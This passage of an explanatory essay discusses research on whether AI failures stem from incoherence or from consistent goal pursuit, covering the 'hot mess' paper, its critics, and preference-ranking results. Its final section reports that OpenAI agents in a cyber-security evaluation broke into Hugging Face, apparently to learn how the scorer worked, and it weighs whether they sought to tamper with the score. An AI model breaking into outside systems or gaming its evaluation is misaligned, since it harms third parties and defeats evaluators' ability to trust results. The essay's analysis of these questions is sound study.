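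When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers over E attempts at a science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias didn't change. If 80% of a model's error came from variance, averaging four attempts would lower that share to 50%, and averaging 32 would lower it to 11%. Averaging works for questions but seldom for actions, because an agent usually can't undo its actions. Allowing more reasoning also made most models slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short attempts.

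Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their theoretical reason is that a language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and among all such systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero, so a random draw would practically never produce one. But this is another counting argument, with the weakness that Belrose and Pope pointed out. Training doesn't draw systems evenly from the space, and developers increasingly reward models for achieving results.

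All of the paper's tasks, however, had a clear right answer, so the models had been trained to do roughly what the researchers wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, as with the delivery van that earned points for every mile, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models become more capable.

### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Critics mostly objected to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the word's technical meaning is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between this and the ordinary meaning. RobertM also thought that the experiments couldn't support conclusions about future alignment problems, whatever their results. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that AI companies are competing to do well on a benchmark that measures how long a task a model can complete, made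 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It would be odd for models to improve at this while becoming less coherent in the ordinary sense.

A chess player can fit one of the two meanings without fitting the other. Someone who always tries to win may lose to a stronger opponent through a different blunder in every game. Almost all of the player's error comes from variance, even though the goal never changes. We should expect this pattern from any agent working at the limit of its abilities, including a paperclip maximiser that keeps making different mistakes in the design of its factory.

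The share of error due to variance can also rise just because a model improves. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With squared errors, which Hägele and colleagues used in one version of their analysis, variance accounts for 60% of the error. If the model improves to 90% correct and still gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the share rises to 90%. Over a whole set of questions, the share can fall instead if the remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions the model always gets wrong.

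*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues more generally that some of the results also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models being tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

So the study doesn't show whether a model has one goal, several or none. It is evidence against one part of the usual picture, that the agent reliably carries out long plans to achieve its fixed goal. The models Hägele and colleagues tested didn't do this on difficult tasks, even when the goal was simply to give the right answer. Those models were from 2025, and more recent ones can complete much longer tasks.

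The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently when each answer is a single letter and still act incoherently over a hundred steps. A consistent ranking makes a model's stated preferences resemble those of an expected utility maximiser, but a full maximiser would also have to act on the ranking.

### What one incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack, which came up in the debate about Shah's post, required more than random twitching.

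A single incident can show that trained agents are able to work together towards a result that nobody asked for. If the agents understood that they were breaking the rules, it is also evidence against any utility function on which staying within the rules outweighs everything else. It can't show how often this happens, because we would also need to know how many evaluations there were in which agents stayed within the rules.

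It also doesn't show what the agents valued. An agent might study the scorer because it wanted a high score, because it wanted to complete its task as the evaluators intended and was unsure what they were looking for, or because it had learned to investigate every obstacle it met. To tell these apart, we would have to change the situation, as we did when we moved the mouse's cheese away from the lamp. If researchers explained the scoring in full, agents that wanted to complete the task as intended should lose interest in the scorer, while agents that wanted the score for its own sake would still have a reason to tamper with it.
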